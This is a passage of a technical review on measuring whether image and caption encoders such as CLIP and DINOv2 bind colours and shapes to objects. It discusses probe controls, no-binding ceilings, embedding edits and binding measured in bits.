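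| *r* red cubes, *g* green spheres, one red sphere, one green cube | *r* + 1 | *g* + 1 | *g* + 1 | *r* + 1 | *r* + *g* + 2 |
| *r* + 1 red cubes, *g* + 1 green spheres | *r* + 1 | *g* + 1 | *g* + 1 | *r* + 1 | *r* + *g* + 2 |

Every count, including the total, is now the same with and without the target. The two scenes are a swap pair with extra objects around it, so a bag with counts cannot score above 50%. Michalkiewicz and colleagues made their pairs this way, by swapping the target's colour or shape with another object's.

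In the repaired task, a green cube appears whenever a red sphere does, so the probe may detect the cube instead. That would still be evidence of binding, since "green cube" is also a conjunction, but not evidence that the model represents red spheres in particular. With only two colours and two shapes, this problem is unavoidable, because if the numbers of red objects, green objects, spheres and cubes are all fixed, adding a red sphere always requires adding a green cube. A third colour avoids this, because some pairs of scenes can trade a red sphere and a blue cube for a red cube and a blue sphere, while green cubes appear equally often under both answers.

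### Controls on the probe

Even with good scenes, a probe may learn the answer from its training labels instead of finding it in the model's activations. The best-known control for this comes from research on language models. A probe for parts of speech may learn that "walk" is a verb by memorising the word, without using anything the model represents about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe on these labels. Since the labels have no connection with grammar, the second probe can only memorise. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

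Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had higher selectivity than small deep networks at similar accuracy. They also compared a layer of the language model ELMo with a baseline of random representations. The two had similar accuracy on parts of speech, but ELMo's layer had much higher selectivity.

Later work disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but under the control it always has the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, which implies that control accuracy should be about the same for any representation. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so some representations make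 memorising easier than others. A difference in selectivity between two models may therefore come partly from the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels. Its experiments suggest that this measure is less sensitive to probe settings.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still presents the method as a baseline, and notes that low selectivity means a probe may have exploited something irrelevant. But giving each word a random label does not translate directly to tests of binding. If a researcher gave each conjunction a random label, a probe would have to detect which conjunctions are present to learn the labels, so the control would itself require binding.

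A more useful example is *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which fits the control to a known shortcut. Its probes distinguish a language model's internal states that lead to success from those that do not. A probe could do well by inferring a state's position in the sequence and predicting the success rate at that position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but means the labels no longer match the individual states. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

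A probe for binding can take a shortcut by using only the list of attributes in a scene. To control for this, researchers can group scenes that have the same attributes in the same numbers, shuffle the answers within each group, and train and test the probe again. Shuffling preserves the proportion of "yes" answers for each list but removes the link between the answers and how the attributes are paired. In the test with the 98.4% ceiling, the bag's rule scores as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, so the selectivity is zero. On a set of swap pairs, accuracy on the shuffled labels should fall to about 50%.

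### Controls on the model

Comparing a model with an untrained copy of itself shows what training contributed, but only if the researcher runs the untrained copy. In the main colour-probing experiment by Koishigarina and colleagues, the "Random" row gives the score for blind guessing rather than the score of an untrained encoder. It is calculated as one divided by the number of attribute values, or 0.12 for eight colours.

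The baseline in the table is also well below the no-binding ceiling. The two objects in their CLEVR scenes have the same colour one time in eight, and a bag of attributes is then enough to give the colour of both. In the other seven cases out of eight, the bag only narrows the answer to two colours, so a guess is right half the time. The ceiling is therefore 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56.25%, over four times the baseline.

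A third comparison uses an encoder trained to keep only attributes. Koishigarina and colleagues gave CLIP's encoders new random weights and trained them to predict the proportions of the attributes in the input, without rewarding them for linking attributes to objects. Linear probes for the colour of a given object then scored 0.66 on images and 0.85 on captions, lower than with the original CLIP. The caption score is still far above 56.25%, so that encoder cannot have been a perfect bag, although the researchers take the results as confirmation that a bag lacks the structure needed for binding. The image score is less clear evidence because the test set had only 19 combinations.

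An attribute-only encoder is trained to report attributes but can still retain other information, including how they are paired, so it is a tougher baseline than the calculated ceiling. If a trained model beats the ceiling but not this encoder, its pairing information may be only a by-product of learning to recognise attributes.

### A protocol and what its outcomes show

The order of the steps matters, because some results have no clear meaning until an earlier check has succeeded.

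1. Choose the question and calculate the no-binding ceiling, for a bag that keeps counts as well as for one that keeps only presence. Include any other information that the probe receives.
2. Build the scenes in sets of four, with both members of a swap pair in both orders. Equalise the areas of the shapes, and add distractors that share one attribute with the target.
3. Put all four scenes of a set in the same split. Hold out combinations of objects, and hold out whole conjunctions in a separate test.
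4. Check that probes can read each single attribute, first from objects shown alone and then from the full scenes.
5. Train linear, quadratic and, where there are several vectors, attention probes on the binding question. Score them by picture, by pair and by set of four.
6. Repeat the test with answers shuffled among scenes that have the same attributes, with an untrained encoder, and with an encoder trained only on attributes.
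7. If the pairing is readable, change it in the activations and observe whether the model's output changes accordingly.

| Outcome | What one can conclude |
|---|---|
| The probes cannot read the single attributes | Nothing about binding, because the attributes themselves may be missing or unreadable |
| They read the attributes, but no probe beats the ceiling on the binding question | These probes found no pairing in these vectors; other vectors in the model may still contain it |
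| Quadratic or attention probes beat the ceiling and linear probes do not | The pairing is present but a weighted sum cannot read it |
| A probe beats the ceiling, but does equally well on an untrained encoder | The pairing survives from the input, with no evidence that training contributed |
| A probe beats the ceiling and the untrained encoder, but not the attribute-only encoder | Training made the pairing more readable, perhaps only as a by-product of recognising attributes |
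| A probe beats the ceiling and both comparison encoders on familiar conjunctions | The trained model preserves pairing beyond what attribute training explains, at least for conjunctions the probe has met |
| It also succeeds on conjunctions held out of the probe's training | The code for pairing carries over to combinations new to the probe, though the model may have met them in its own training |
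| Changing the pairing in the activations changes the output to match | The model uses the pairing on this task |

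## Single-vector embeddings: decoding objects and editing them

CLIP matches images with captions by comparing a single vector for the image with a single vector for the text. Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether this comparison is sensitive to binding. They gave CLIP two captions for each image, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube". CLIP chose the correct caption for 58% of test images in their CLEVR scenes of simple solids, 53% in PUG:SPAR and 50% in PUG:SPARE, where guessing gives 50%. The 8 points above chance in CLEVR are probably noise, since the test set has only 19 combinations of objects and CLIP scored 49% on the larger training portion.

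Earlier work, including the ARO benchmark and a study by Lewis and colleagues, had found similar failures. One natural reading was that CLIP's vectors are bags of attributes, which don't record which attribute belongs to which object. Because the score depends on two vectors and the rule that compares them, it is also possible that only one vector lacks this pairing, or that both contain it in forms the rule can't match.

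### One probe for each object

To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained linear probes on image vectors alone and on caption vectors alone. Each probe predicts the colour of one kind of object. The lion probe, for example, receives only scenes that contain a lion.

The most informative result comes from PUG:SPARE, which has 12 kinds of animal, 8 colours and 4 backgrounds. The two animals in a picture never share a colour, so there are 3,696 possible pairs of coloured animals. The researchers rendered these pairs in various positions to make 88,704 images.

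| Dataset | Bag ceiling for the probes | Probe on images | Probe on captions | CLIP choosing between captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% | 58% |
| PUG:SPAR | 50% | 99% | 99% | 53% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 50% |

On all three datasets, the probes score far above the no-binding ceiling as well as the paper's lower baseline of blind guessing. The PUG:SPAR score is weaker evidence of binding because its scenes contain a position shortcut. These results are for CLIP ViT-L/14. Two smaller versions of CLIP scored 90% to 92% on CLEVR and PUG:SPARE images.

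The test scenes are new combinations of familiar objects. About 80% of all combinations are in the training set, so a test scene's swap partner is usually there too, which means the ceiling favors a bag-of-attributes representation. PUG:SPARE has about 62 unseen combinations per animal, enough for a reliable estimate, compared with about 13 per shape in CLEVR.

### How much of the pairing CLIP learned

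These scores don't show how much of the pairing came from training. The attribute-only encoder that Koishigarina and colleagues used for comparison scored 66% on CLEVR images and 85% on captions, which covers 22% and 66% of the gap between the 56% ceiling and a perfect score. CLIP covers 91% and 100% of that gap.

The 66% could be luck. The three shape probes have about 39 test combinations in total, and if each counts as one trial, a perfect bag of attributes would score at least 66% about one time in nine. The 85% on captions is much too high to be luck. A caption puts each colour next to its shape, so an encoder that learns to pick out colour words may well keep some trace of the neighbouring word.

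Another problem with this comparison is that the encoder learned to report colours (the paper's "attributes"), but its training didn't require it to represent shapes (the paper's "objects"). A probe cannot give the cube's colour if the vector doesn't distinguish cubes from spheres. CLIP's 30-point lead on images may therefore come partly from better recognition of shapes. An encoder trained to report both colours and shapes would have been a fairer control.

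Uselis and colleagues later ran the control missing from this study, a CLIP model with random weights. Their object test is harder because a linear probe must rank both objects in a PUG:SPARE picture above all 94 absent combinations. A perfect bag of attributes, which records every attribute but not which object has it, leaves two possible pairings, so the probe would pass half the time. It passed 71% of the time with the untrained image encoder and 96% with the trained one, although an appendix table for PUG:SPARE gives 88% for the trained one. On captions, the probe scored 60% with the untrained encoder and 100% with the trained one.

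An untrained encoder achieves 21 of the 46 points by which CLIP's image vectors beat the ceiling, or 21 of 38 with the appendix figure. A random network computes many nonlinear functions of the image, some of which will depend on colour and shape together. The paper also doesn't specify whether the probes were scored on new scenes, so memorisation may have helped the untrained encoder.

Only part of the gain from training reflects better binding. On attributes alone, the untrained image encoder ranked the right values first in 76% of cases, against 94% for CLIP, so much of the improvement on objects may come from recognising animals and colours more reliably. There is strong evidence that CLIP's single vectors contain the pairing of attributes with objects, but much weaker evidence that CLIP learned to pair them.

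### Scenes with more objects

Koishigarina and colleagues repeated their probing on CLEVR scenes with up to ten objects. A shape could occur several times in a scene, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave every colour in which that shape appeared. Accuracy stayed above 80% on captions but fell on images from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in the most crowded scenes. The researchers suggest that captions do better because each object has its own words, whereas the image encoder has to separate objects within a shared field of pixels.

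Accuracy on images falls as the number of objects grows, but the highest accuracy possible without binding falls much faster. If a scene has six objects in six colours and two of them are cubes, a bag of attributes leaves 15 possible pairs of colours for the cubes, so a guess would be right 6.7% of the time. The image vectors' advantage over a bag of attributes therefore probably grows with the number of objects, even though the decline in accuracy looks like a gradual loss of binding.

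The researchers used conjunction search as a further test of whether CLIP's image encoder was at fault for the poor performance on this task of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on that encoder. But a probe can pass by counting attributes, so the probes' success on CLIP's vectors doesn't establish where LLaVA-1.5 loses track of which attributes belong together.

### Aligning captions with images

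If images and captions both carry the pairing in a linear form, a linear map might bring the two into line. Koishigarina and colleagues call their version LABCLIP. It replaces CLIP's score for an image vector *i* and a caption vector *t* with

score = *i* · (*A* *t*)

where *A* is a square matrix with 589,824 weights. It starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the caption vector unchanged. The researchers then adjusted *A* so that each image scored higher with its own caption than with other captions, including copies with the colours exchanged, and left both encoders frozen. Accuracy at choosing between the true and the swapped caption rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE.

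If CLIP's vectors held only a bag of attributes, any matrix would favour the same caption for both scenes of a swap pair. The result therefore shows that the vectors contain the pairing, at least for these scenes, so a missing pairing cannot explain why CLIP confuses their captions.

It adds less to the probing results than it seems to, however. Suppose that *p*ₖ is a linear detector for conjunction *k* in image vectors, and *q*ₖ is a detector for the same conjunction in caption vectors. Setting *A* to the sum of all the products *p*ₖ*q*ₖᵀ gives

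*i* · (*A* *t*) = Σₖ (*p*ₖ · *i*)(*q*ₖ · *t*)

which counts the conjunctions that the image and the caption have in common. CLEVR has only 24 conjunctions and PUG:SPARE has 96, so a matrix 768 entries wide has ample room for them all. LABCLIP may have learned something like a bilingual dictionary, with a separate entry for each conjunction. That would explain why it fails when whole conjunctions are missing from its training.

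The probes' weights also suggest that CLIP uses different codes for images and captions. The mapping raised the cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and the caption probes from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR and from 0.09 to 0.65 on PUG:SPARE.

Koishigarina and colleagues suspect that the codes differ because CLIP's training never rewards matching them. An encoder can usually pick the right caption from a batch based on which things are present, since few other captions mention the same things in a different arrangement. Such captions are more common in their synthetic data, which reuses a small vocabulary. Training *A* on this data without any deliberately swapped captions still gave 95% on CLEVR and 90% on PUG:SPARE.

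The gains on photographs were smaller. The researchers trained *A* on captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, with shuffled nouns and adjectives as the wrong captions. On the part of the SugarCrepe benchmark where the wrong caption swaps words, accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, close to the 75% of a CLIP model with all its weights retrained. But a matrix trained without shuffled captions reached 69%, so more than half of the gain came from fitting COCO. Accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs, without further training, fell from 56% to 46%.

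### Scenes as sums of object vectors

A linear probe can read the pairing from a single vector if each conjunction makes its own contribution to that vector. Uselis and colleagues tested for such contributions by estimating a vector for each object, usually by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. They then checked how closely the sum of two object vectors matches the embedding of a scene with both objects.

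The sums account for 75% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors on PUG:SPARE and 90% in its caption vectors. Giving each object a separate vector for each position in the scene raises these figures to 84% and 92%. The figures for DINOv2's image vectors are close to those for CLIP's, at 78% without the position-specific vectors and 86% with them, so the structure doesn't depend on training with captions.

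This alone is not evidence of binding, because a bag of attributes is also a sum of object vectors. The relevant measure is how much better object vectors do than attribute vectors.

| Encoder | Variance explained by attributes | Variance explained by objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 30% | 75% |
| CLIP, images, separate vectors for each position | 71% | 84% |
| Untrained, images | 14% | 47% |
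| Untrained, images, separate vectors for each position | 34% | 53% |
| CLIP, captions | 83% | 90% |

The sum of a vector for "red on the left" and one for "lion on the left" is enough to tell which animal is red. The 71% that Uselis and colleagues attribute to a bag of attributes can therefore include binding. The 30% that attribute vectors without positions explain is closer to the share for a true bag. The extra variance that objects explain isn't a direct measure of binding, since the fit uses 96 object vectors and only 20 attribute vectors, and the untrained encoder shows a similar gain.

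Editing is a better test. The researchers took the embedding of a two-object scene, subtracted the vector for one object and added the vector for a version of it with one attribute changed. Turning a red cube into a blue one, for instance, means computing

edited vector = scene vector − *v*(red cube) + *v*(blue cube)

They then searched all the real scene embeddings for the one nearest to the edited vector. With a perfect bag, the edited vector would be equally close to the intended scene and its swap partner, so the search would succeed about half the time. They also used probes to check whether the edited vector contained the intended objects.

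| Embeddings edited | No shared attribute: probe | No shared attribute: search | Shared attribute: probe | Shared attribute: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, captions | 99% | 99% | 86% | 73% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, CLEVR | 98% | 100% | 77% | 38% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, CLEVR | 98% | 98% | 80% | 10% |
| DINOv2, CLEVR | 97% | 89% | 95% | 30% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, flat shapes | 98% | 99% | 68% | 14% |

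The edits work almost perfectly when the two objects in the original scene share no attributes. They also work with object vectors taken from pictures of single objects, finding the right CLEVR scene 97% of the time. Those vectors cannot contain information from the two-object scenes, so this result is good evidence that CLIP adds together much the same object vectors in different scenes.

When the objects share an attribute, the search usually fails, and most of the scores are below the 50% that a bag could reach. The edits must therefore do more damage than mixing up which attributes belong to which object. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the two objects' contributions to the vector overlap. If a red cube and a red sphere together add only slightly more red than either does alone, subtracting all of the cube's red also removes some of the sphere's. Smaller edits often worked better in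 these scenes, as this explanation predicts.

Errors in the edited vectors affect the probes less than they affect the search for the nearest vector. For DINOv2, the probes found the intended objects in 95% of the edited vectors with a shared attribute, while the nearest real scene was the right one only 30% of the time. A probe can ignore errors in directions irrelevant to what it decodes, but the search is affected by errors in every direction.

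The additive pattern extends beyond two-object synthetic scenes. In CLEVR scenes with three objects, probes on the summed vectors were right 93% of the time and the search was right 76% of the time. For a more natural test, the researchers used the image generator Gemini Nano Banana 2 to make 625 product photographs of pairs such as a striped mug and a floral vase. They compared the sum of two object vectors with four photographs: the right one, one with the patterns exchanged and two random others. The right one was closest 81% of the time. The paper compares this with 25% for guessing, but a bag would get about 50% because it can't distinguish the right photograph from the one with the patterns exchanged.

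These experiments all edit a vector and then inspect it. They show that the object parts can be moved separately, but no later system had to act on the edited vector.

### Removing the attributes

Each object vector can be split further into *u* terms for its attributes and a *w* term for their combination, such as *w*(red lion). If the probes rely on the *w* term, they should still find objects after the *u* terms are removed. Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each attribute by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it, subtracted both objects' attribute vectors from each scene's embedding, and trained new probes on the remainder. In a second version, they subtracted the whole object vectors.

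| Encoder | Attributes, before | Attributes, without attribute vectors | Objects, before | Objects, without attribute vectors | Objects, without object vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 94% | 5% | 96% | 85% | 1% |
| CLIP, captions | 100% | 6% | 100% | 99% | 4% |
| Untrained, images | 76% | 6% | 71% | 66% | 0% |
| Untrained, captions | 94% | 2% | 60% | 26% | 1% |

A probe can find the red lion in a vector where no probe can find red. Subtracting the averages makes the *w* terms for each colour cancel out across the animals. If lions and zebras were the only animals, *w*(red zebra) would be the exact opposite of *w*(red lion), so a linear detector's responses to red in the two animals would average zero. A detector for red lions needs only *w*(red lion), which remains after the subtraction.

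The subtraction cannot have introduced the pairing, because both scenes in a swap pair have the same attributes and so have the same vectors subtracted. Any difference that remains between them was there before. CLIP scores 85% on the remainder, well above the 50% a bag of attributes could reach. This is the most direct evidence in the study that CLIP's image vectors contain *w* terms.

The drops to nearly zero are less informative. A linear probe finds a direction in which two groups of scenes have different averages, and subtracting the group averages removes most of that difference for any encoder. The untrained encoder shows the same drops. It also keeps 66% on objects after its attribute vectors are removed, so *w* terms alone don't show that an encoder has been trained.

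As a control, the researchers subtracted the wrong vectors, assigned by a fixed random shuffle. For example, they might subtract the vector for a green zebra from every scene with a red lion. CLIP's object scores stayed above 90%, which they take as evidence that only the correct vectors matter. But the untrained encoder's scores rose from 71% to 88% on images and from 60% to 93% on captions, probably because the shuffle always gives the same wrong vector to the same object, so the vector acts as a label that the new probes can learn. The control therefore can't serve as a neutral comparison.

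### Conjunctions outside the training set

The *w* terms might follow a rule, so that *w* for red lions, red zebras and blue lions would be enough to work out *w* for blue zebras. Or each might be an arbitrary vector. The difference matters for CLIP because its two encoders learn separately. If both follow the same simple rule, their vectors will match even for conjunctions that neither encoder was trained on. If the vectors are arbitrary, the encoders would have to learn each match separately.

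Uselis and colleagues looked for a rule by training small neural networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its objects' attributes. They trained on scenes made from 10% to 90% of the possible objects and tested on scenes made only from the rest. They scored each predicted embedding with probes trained on the real embeddings.

At their best, the predicted vectors carried the right attributes 97% to 100% of the time, but the right objects only 17% of the time for CLIP images, 10% for DINOv2 images and 21% for CLIP captions. Two kinds of predictor based on decision trees did no better. The researchers conclude that CLIP's way of combining attributes is too complex to generalise, and that this may be why its images and captions don't match.

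A sensible guess from attributes alone would get the objects right about half the time, so the low scores partly reflect the probes, which rely on *w* terms that the predictors got wrong. The datasets are also small. CLEVR has 24 conjunctions, so a predictor has at most 21 or 22 to learn the rule from. The result shows that these predictors found no rule, and the researchers accept that complexity in this sense depends on the kind of predictor.

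To test whether any model of this type can do better, they then trained about 500 small ones from scratch. Each had one transformer for scenes of up to two objects and another for queries, which named either one attribute or one object. As in CLIP, each transformer produced a single vector, and training made the vectors of matching scenes and queries similar. The wrong answers in training included objects with swapped attributes, so the training, unlike CLIP's, directly rewarded binding attributes to objects.

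At test time, the models had to recognise objects whose combination of attributes never occurred in training, and choose them over objects made by swapping attributes within the scene. With 400 possible objects, the models did this well once they had trained on about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects used in training rose from 30% to 40%. Models can therefore bind attributes in new combinations even when they represent each scene as a single vector.

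Most of these scene encoders, however, read symbols instead of pictures. Markers show where each object starts and ends, so the encoders don't have to find the objects. The researchers repeated the experiment on images of squares with one colour inside and another on the border, and got similar results even when the squares were noisy and overlapped.

The small predictors that failed on CLIP succeeded on these models, which suggests that the models do follow a rule. To find its form, the researchers fitted three formulas to the scene vectors. For a first object with colour *c*₁ and shape *s*₁ and a second with *c*₂ and *s*₂, the formulas are:

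- *Additive:* *u*(*c*₁) + *u*(*s*₁) + *u*(*c*₂) + *u*(*s*₂)
- *Products within objects:* the additive formula plus *v*₁(*c*₁) ∘ *v*₁(*s*₁) + *v*₂(*c*₂) ∘ *v*₂(*s*₂)
- *One product for the scene:* the additive formula plus *v*₁(*c*₁) ∘ *v*₁(*s*₁) ∘ *v*₂(*c*₂) ∘ *v*₂(*s*₂)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are separate sets of vectors for the first and second object. Products generalise because they reuse the same colour and shape vectors. Eight of each are enough to compute a product for each of the 64 conjunctions, including those that never occurred in training.

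All three formulas predicted the attributes of new objects well. The additive formula failed to predict the objects themselves, the formula with products within objects did better, and the formula with a single product for the scene did best. The models that recognised new objects most accurately were also the ones that the single-product formula fitted best. When fitted to CLIP and DINOv2, this formula recovered attributes but almost no objects.

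The winning formula relies on position as much as on multiplication. It distinguishes the scenes only because a colour has a different vector in the first object than in the second. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ were the same, swapping the two colours would not change the product, and the formula would be a bag of attributes. The additive formula has no vectors for position, so the two formulas differ in both position and multiplication. Products probably do matter, since a linear probe cannot detect a red square in either position from separate records of colour and shape. Testing an additive formula with positions would have shown how much they matter.

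### Two faces and matching by similarity

Two other studies of single vectors found much weaker binding, and both used a different method to query an object's attributes. Kutluozen and colleagues found that linear probes on DINOv3 explained 92% of the variance in the 15 attributes of a single cartoon face, such as eye spacing and skin colour. In their two-face test, no attribute exceeded about 45%.

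The no-binding ceiling is the share of variance a representation can explain without binding attributes to faces. Suppose a representation is a bag of attributes that contains both faces' mouth widths, *a* and *b*, but not which width belongs to which face. The best guess for the left face is their average, and the error is half the difference between them. If the two widths are independent with variance σ², the error has variance (σ² + σ²)/4 = σ²/2, so a bag can explain 50%. The same applies to every attribute except horizontal position, which by definition differs between the left and right faces. The pretrained model's scores are below this ceiling, so they are not evidence of binding.

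An untrained copy of DINOv3 did as well as the pretrained one on face position, size and skin colour. With a single face, probes on both had explained more than 85% of the variance in these attributes. If the probes could recover only an average of the two faces, they would explain about half as much. Training helped only partly with the eyes and mouths.

This is consistent with the results for CLIP and DINOv2 on coloured animals, where a probe for lions could rely on a fixed vector for each coloured lion. The face on the left varies between pictures, because the same face may be on the left in one and on the right in the next.

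The matching test by Chung and Kim used no trained probes. It covered 26 encoders, and an encoder succeeded on a query when the most similar vector was that of the correct picture. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which train a network to avoid redundancy between the entries of its vector, did best at 44.6% and 43.6%. The three CLIP models scored between 12.6% and 13.8%.

It is unclear whether CLIP scored at chance or below it, because the paper gives chance as 25% in one passage but describes 13% as near chance in another. Eight of the encoders scored between 12.4% and 13.8%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight pictures.

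The study's main question was whether simpler properties of an encoder predict these scores. How evenly its vectors spread out in all directions, which many training methods try to improve, had almost no relation to binding, with a correlation of 0.11. A measure of sensitivity did better. Chung and Kim estimated how strongly small changes to the input change the output in different directions, and from these strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on they computed

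effective rank = (Σσ)² / Σσ²

which is high when the encoder responds to many independent kinds of change about equally. Its correlation with the binding score was 0.69. They attribute the success of Barlow Twins and VICReg to training objectives that keep this number high. But the three best encoders are also the only three built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, so the ranking alone can't separate the objective from the architecture.

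They also tried comparing vectors using nearest neighbours and the main directions of local variation, but neither method improved on plain similarity. They infer from this that the linear accessibility of binding depends on pretraining. A trained linear probe would have tested that directly, and on PUG:SPARE such probes succeed with the same family of CLIP models. Similarity gives most weight to whatever varies most between vectors, and in this task the query and the correct picture differ in every colour. A vector can encode the pairing even if the pairing changes its direction too little to determine which picture is nearest.

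## Measuring binding in bits

Accuracy, explained variance and nearest-vector search each have a different maximum score for representations without binding, so their scores are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues instead measure binding in bits, the same unit for every model and dataset.

### Separating binding from attributes

Let *Z* be the representation, *F* the attribute code (the paper's "feature code") and *O* the object code. The entropy *H*(*O*) is the average of −log₂ *p*(*o*) over scenes, or roughly the number of yes/no questions needed to pin down which objects are present. *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal decoder of *Z*. Huang and colleagues call the difference binding information:

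*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

The name "binding information" is a little misleading, because most of these bits may be about attributes. Suppose every scene has two objects, with two different colours and two different shapes drawn from eight of each. There are 28 × 28 = 784 possible lists of attributes, worth 9.61 bits, and each list allows two pairings, so *H*(*O*) is 10.61 bits. A perfect bag of attributes supplies 9.61 of those bits, or 91%, without representing which colour goes with which shape.

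Conditional binding information removes this credit by counting only what *Z* adds for someone who already knows the attributes:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *H*(*O* | *F*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*, *F*)

In the example, this is 0 for the bag and 1 bit for a representation that binds perfectly. Dividing by *H*(*O* | *F*) turns it into a share of the available bits, which makes datasets of different sizes easier to compare.

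Measuring it directly would require a probe that receives *F* as well as *Z*. The paper avoids this with an identity:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*F*; *Z*)

By the chain rule for information, the total information *Z* provides about *O* and *F* together is *I*(*F*; *Z*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*). A full list of the objects determines the list of attributes, so this total also equals *I*(*O*; *Z*). Equating the two expressions and rearranging gives the identity. It would fail if *F* included something that the objects don't determine, such as the colour of the background.

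If scenes A and B, the swap pair from the start, are equally likely, *O* has one bit of entropy. Both scenes have the same attribute code, so *H*(*F*) and *I*(*F*; *Z*) are zero. A bag leaves the whole bit of *O* unresolved. If the best decoder of *Z* is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the conditional binding information is 0.53 bits.

### Estimating the uncertainty with probes

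For computer-generated scenes, the researchers can calculate *H*(*O*) and *H*(*F*) by counting. They estimate *H*(*O* | *Z*) with a probe that gives a probability *q* to every possible object code. The probe's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ *q* for the correct code, and it has two parts:

loss = *H*(*O* | *Z*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the ideal ones. It is never negative, so *H*(*O*) minus the loss is a lower bound on the binding information.

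With 64 possible objects there are 2⁶⁴ conceivable object codes, far too many for one classifier. Huang and colleagues therefore train one yes/no probe per object and give each the correct answers for the objects before it:

*q*(*o* | *z*) = *q*(*o*₁ | *z*) × *q*(*o*₂ | *o*₁, *z*) × *q*(*o*₃ | *o*₁, *o*₂, *z*) × …

The losses of the separate probes add up to the loss for the whole code when each probe is given the earlier answers. For the swap pair with a bag, "Is there a red square?" has a loss of one bit, and the questions about the other three objects then add nothing. Without the earlier answers, each of the four questions has a loss of one bit, and the estimate is 1 − 4 = −3 bits. In the main experiment, withholding the earlier answers raised the loss of the quadratic probes from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

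### Eighteen objects in one picture

The main test uses ColorShape, the set of pictures that each contain 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. The test set contains 131 attribute codes, so *H*(*F*) = log₂ 131 = 7.0 bits. For each code, there are 8,058,525,440 ways to choose 18 objects that use every colour and shape, so 32.9 bits remain once the attributes are known. *H*(*O*) is therefore 7.0 + 32.9 = 39.9 bits.

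The model is DINOv2-Large. Error reduction is relative to always answering "absent".

| Probe and input | Reduction in object errors | Loss on objects (bits) | Binding information (bits) | Conditional binding information (bits) | Share of the 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, CLS | 37.4% | 34.2 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Quadratic, CLS | 63.0% | 22.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Deep network, CLS | 64.4% | 20.6 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
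| Attention, patch tokens | 96.8% | 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

The deep probe has about 46 times as many weights as the quadratic one but gains only 1.4 bits. Huang and colleagues infer that most of the object information in CLS is quadratic, provided that the deep probe finds nearly all of it. They also tried a quadratic probe that scores each object by the dot product between a colour projection and a shape projection of the vector. All red objects share the same colour weights, and all squares share the same shape weights. This probe has a sixth of the weights and loses only 2.4 bits more. Much of what the quadratic probes find therefore follows a pattern common to many objects.

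The researchers used attention probes with a quadratic readout on the patch tokens. When the object is present, the highest attention weight almost always falls on one of its patches. The final layer of DINOv2 therefore keeps nearly all of the object information somewhere in its patch grid, whether or not a later system uses it. Probes on CLS, the summary vector, recover less than half of that information.

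### The linear score, recalculated

A 37.4% reduction in errors and a 0.8% share of the bits seem hard to reconcile, since they describe the same linear probes. The published entropies and losses show where the bits go:

binding information = 39.9 − 34.2 = 5.7 bits

attribute information = 7.0 − 1.6 = 5.4 bits

conditional binding information = 5.7 − 5.4 = 0.3 bits

The 1.6 in the middle line is the loss of a quadratic attribute probe. The paper uses this figure for all three probes on CLS so that only the object probe varies. This lowers the scores of the linear object probes by subtracting attribute information that linear probes cannot fully decode. A linear attribute probe has a loss of 4.4 bits, so it recovers only 2.6 bits. Subtracting 2.6 bits instead gives a linear score of 5.7 − 2.6 = 3.1 bits, or about 9% of the total.

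*Conditional probing* (2021) helps explain why the choice matters. A probe's cross-entropy estimates how much information its probe family can use, and subtracting a baseline compares two such estimates. If one is for linear probes and the other for quadratic probes, the difference doesn't measure what either family can use. A cleaner test would give a linear object probe the correct attribute code and measure how much its loss falls when it also receives CLS.

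Neither 0.8% nor 9% is the right figure for "linear binding", but both are small. The accuracy looks more impressive, because a 37.4% error reduction corresponds to 82.4% of answers correct, which is above the 77% that a bag could reach with the help of the earlier answers. However, the 77% limit is for a bag that records only which attributes are present.

### Counts without pairing

The number of objects with each attribute varies across the ColorShape pictures. One picture may have five red objects and two squares, and another two red objects and four squares. Given a bag that keeps these counts, one can answer "yes" to "Is there a red square?" if the number of red objects plus the number of squares is more than six. This rule uses no information about pairing, but it gets about 84% of the 64 answers right, slightly more than the linear probes do. A linear probe could implement it by adding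 the two counts.

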